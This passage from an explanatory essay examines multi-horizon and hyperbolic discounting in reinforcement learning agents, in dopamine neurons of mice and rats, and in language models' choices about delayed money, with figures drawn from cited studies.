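Seeing the clock seems to account for a good part of the first result, since the median improvement falls by more than half, and the mean falls to 15.73%, when both agents can see it. The remaining improvement is still unlikely to be luck. If the two agents were equally good, one chosen in advance would win at least 33 of 50 games only about one time in 60.

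### Consistency or patience

Moghimi and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to time consistency. But changing the weights makes the agent time-consistent and also more patient as the game goes on, and comparing it with the control agent does not separate these effects.

The settings listed in the paper show how large the second effect could be. There are ten discount factors, and k = 0.05. The paper's formula for choosing the factors makes the first one exactly 0. The next four lie between 0.945 and 0.988, and the last five between 0.992 and 0.9985. The table gives each group's share of the total weight. These shares follow from the published formula, but the paper does not report them.

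| Steps since the start | γ = 0 | γ from 0.945 to 0.988 | γ from 0.992 to 0.9985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 1 | 0% | 81% | 19% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The agent with fixed weights stays in the top row for the whole game, so at every step it puts a third of its weight on a value that counts only the immediate reward. It would take 1 point now over 1.5 points at the next step, a fifteenth of a second later. A true hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 would wait for anything above 1.05 points. The consistent agent overvalues immediate reward in this way only on its first move. Ten discount factors fit the curve for k = 0.05 poorly at short delays, though they were enough to find the best plan in all three hyperbolic versions of a small grid problem that Moghimi and colleagues also solved.

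The comparison also depends on the scoring, which uses total reward in a game and so presumably counts late points as much as early ones. By that standard, an agent that soon becomes patient should beat one that stays impatient, whether or not either is consistent. If the agents were instead scored by the hyperbolic objective at the first date, no experiment would be needed to compare them, because a plan that is optimal by that objective scores at least as well as any other.

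Patience is probably not the whole explanation, though. The agent that acts on the highest factor is also time consistent and is more patient than the consistent agent from the start, yet it did worse in 36 games. But it couldn't observe the clock, so an exponential agent with a high discount factor and a clock would be a fairer comparison. Moghimi and colleagues did not include one, or a sophisticated agent that foresees its own later choices, of the kind that Cao and Wang analyse mathematically.

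The test therefore gives people who build hyperbolic agents for games a good reason to let the weights change. It gives much weaker support to the first position as a way of serving several principals. The ten values all predict the same rewards, so nobody is worse off when the agent stops using the most steeply discounted ones. In the hotel example, Bob is worse off, and a higher total score would not address his complaint.

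### Letting the agent learn the weights

If the discount factors are only tools, the agent can also learn how much weight to give each one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns ten values and trains a small network to weight them differently in each state. The network's training signal is undiscounted, so the discount factors only help improve the estimate of an undiscounted total.

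The best single discount factor depends heavily on the task. When an agent gathered 40 rewards from two clusters in a grid, the best factor was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) if the clusters were compact and 0.969 (about 32 steps) if they were spread out. The best factor was also higher when rewards were sparser.

The adaptive agent then faced three tasks in a row without being told which discount factors suited them. Its scores stayed between 36 and 40, close to those of the best single factor for each task. It usually found suitable weights in the first two tasks. In the third, about half of the training runs settled on poor weights, but the agent still learned in every run to reach the main reward before it disappeared. These tasks are small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state, so the method may behave differently in a large network.

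A designer could not use such weights to represent principals, because the agent shifts weight towards whichever discount factor best predicts the total. A principal's claim on the agent does not depend on how useful their discount factor is for prediction.

### Several time horizons in one brain

Animals also seem to learn with several discount factors at once. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now expects or receives, much like the error signal that trains a reinforcement learning agent. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded these neurons in eight mice that had learned four smells, each followed by a drop of water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds.

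If the neurons shared one discount factor, they would all have responded to the different smells in the same proportions. Instead, some responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while others responded almost as much to the smells with longer delays. An exponential curve fitted the 50 neurons in the analysis better on average than a hyperbolic one. In the 2023 preprint, Masset and colleagues estimate an average discount factor of 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward four seconds away would keep about 35% of its value for a neuron one standard deviation above the average and about 1.5% for a neuron one standard deviation below.

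The differences in discount factor between neurons seem to come from the cells rather than the task. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. Neurons with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other, with a correlation of 0.45 in the preprint.

Keeping a separate value for each discount factor preserves information that a single value loses. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 4 after three steps are both worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 0.90 and 2.92. The ratio between the two values is 1.8 for the first reward and 5.83, or 1.8 cubed, for the second. This ratio depends only on the delay, so the agent can work out the delay without knowing the size of the reward. Masset and colleagues used the same principle to work out from the neurons'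 responses when the water would arrive.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, published in the same issue of *Nature*. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the work was done, the neurons together encode a map of possible rewards by time and size. Sousa (2024) describes the corresponding learning method, which learns the joint distribution of reward times and sizes instead of only the discounted average of rewards.

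Time horizons may also differ between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in three parts of the rat striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, discounted future rewards at different rates. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) offers another explanation for regional differences, in which learned values fade at different rates. Differences in forgetting could therefore account for part of the apparent difference in discounting.

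Masset and colleagues suggest that a mixture of exponential neurons could explain why whole animals discount hyperbolically. Their experiments do not test this, because the mice never had to choose between an earlier and a later reward. In their simulations, another network infers what the task requires from the separate values, which do not determine actions directly. This resembles the useful part of Fedus and colleagues' method, the extra predictions, more than a sum with fixed weights. If brains keep the values separate until they need them, an animal could weight them differently in different situations, and the neurons' discount factors alone would not show whether it keeps to its plans.

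### Time preferences in language models

Language models can show a hyperbolic pattern without being designed to. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between a sum of money now and a different sum some months later. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices much better than an exponential curve did, and it tended to fit larger models better than smaller ones.

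The pattern probably comes from the human writing the models trained on, since a model has no use for the money and its training does not normally discount rewards by the month. It could also reflect how hard the comparisons are, which seems to produce the same pattern in people even when a task involves no delay. These models are now old, so their successors may answer differently.

Like most studies of people, this one compares choices made at a single date, so it tests stationarity, not time consistency. For a model working on a long task, the answer may depend on its memory. If it starts each session with no record of when the task began or what it had planned, it has to evaluate every choice afresh, as an agent of the second position does. Giving it the original plan and the date would at least make the first position possible.
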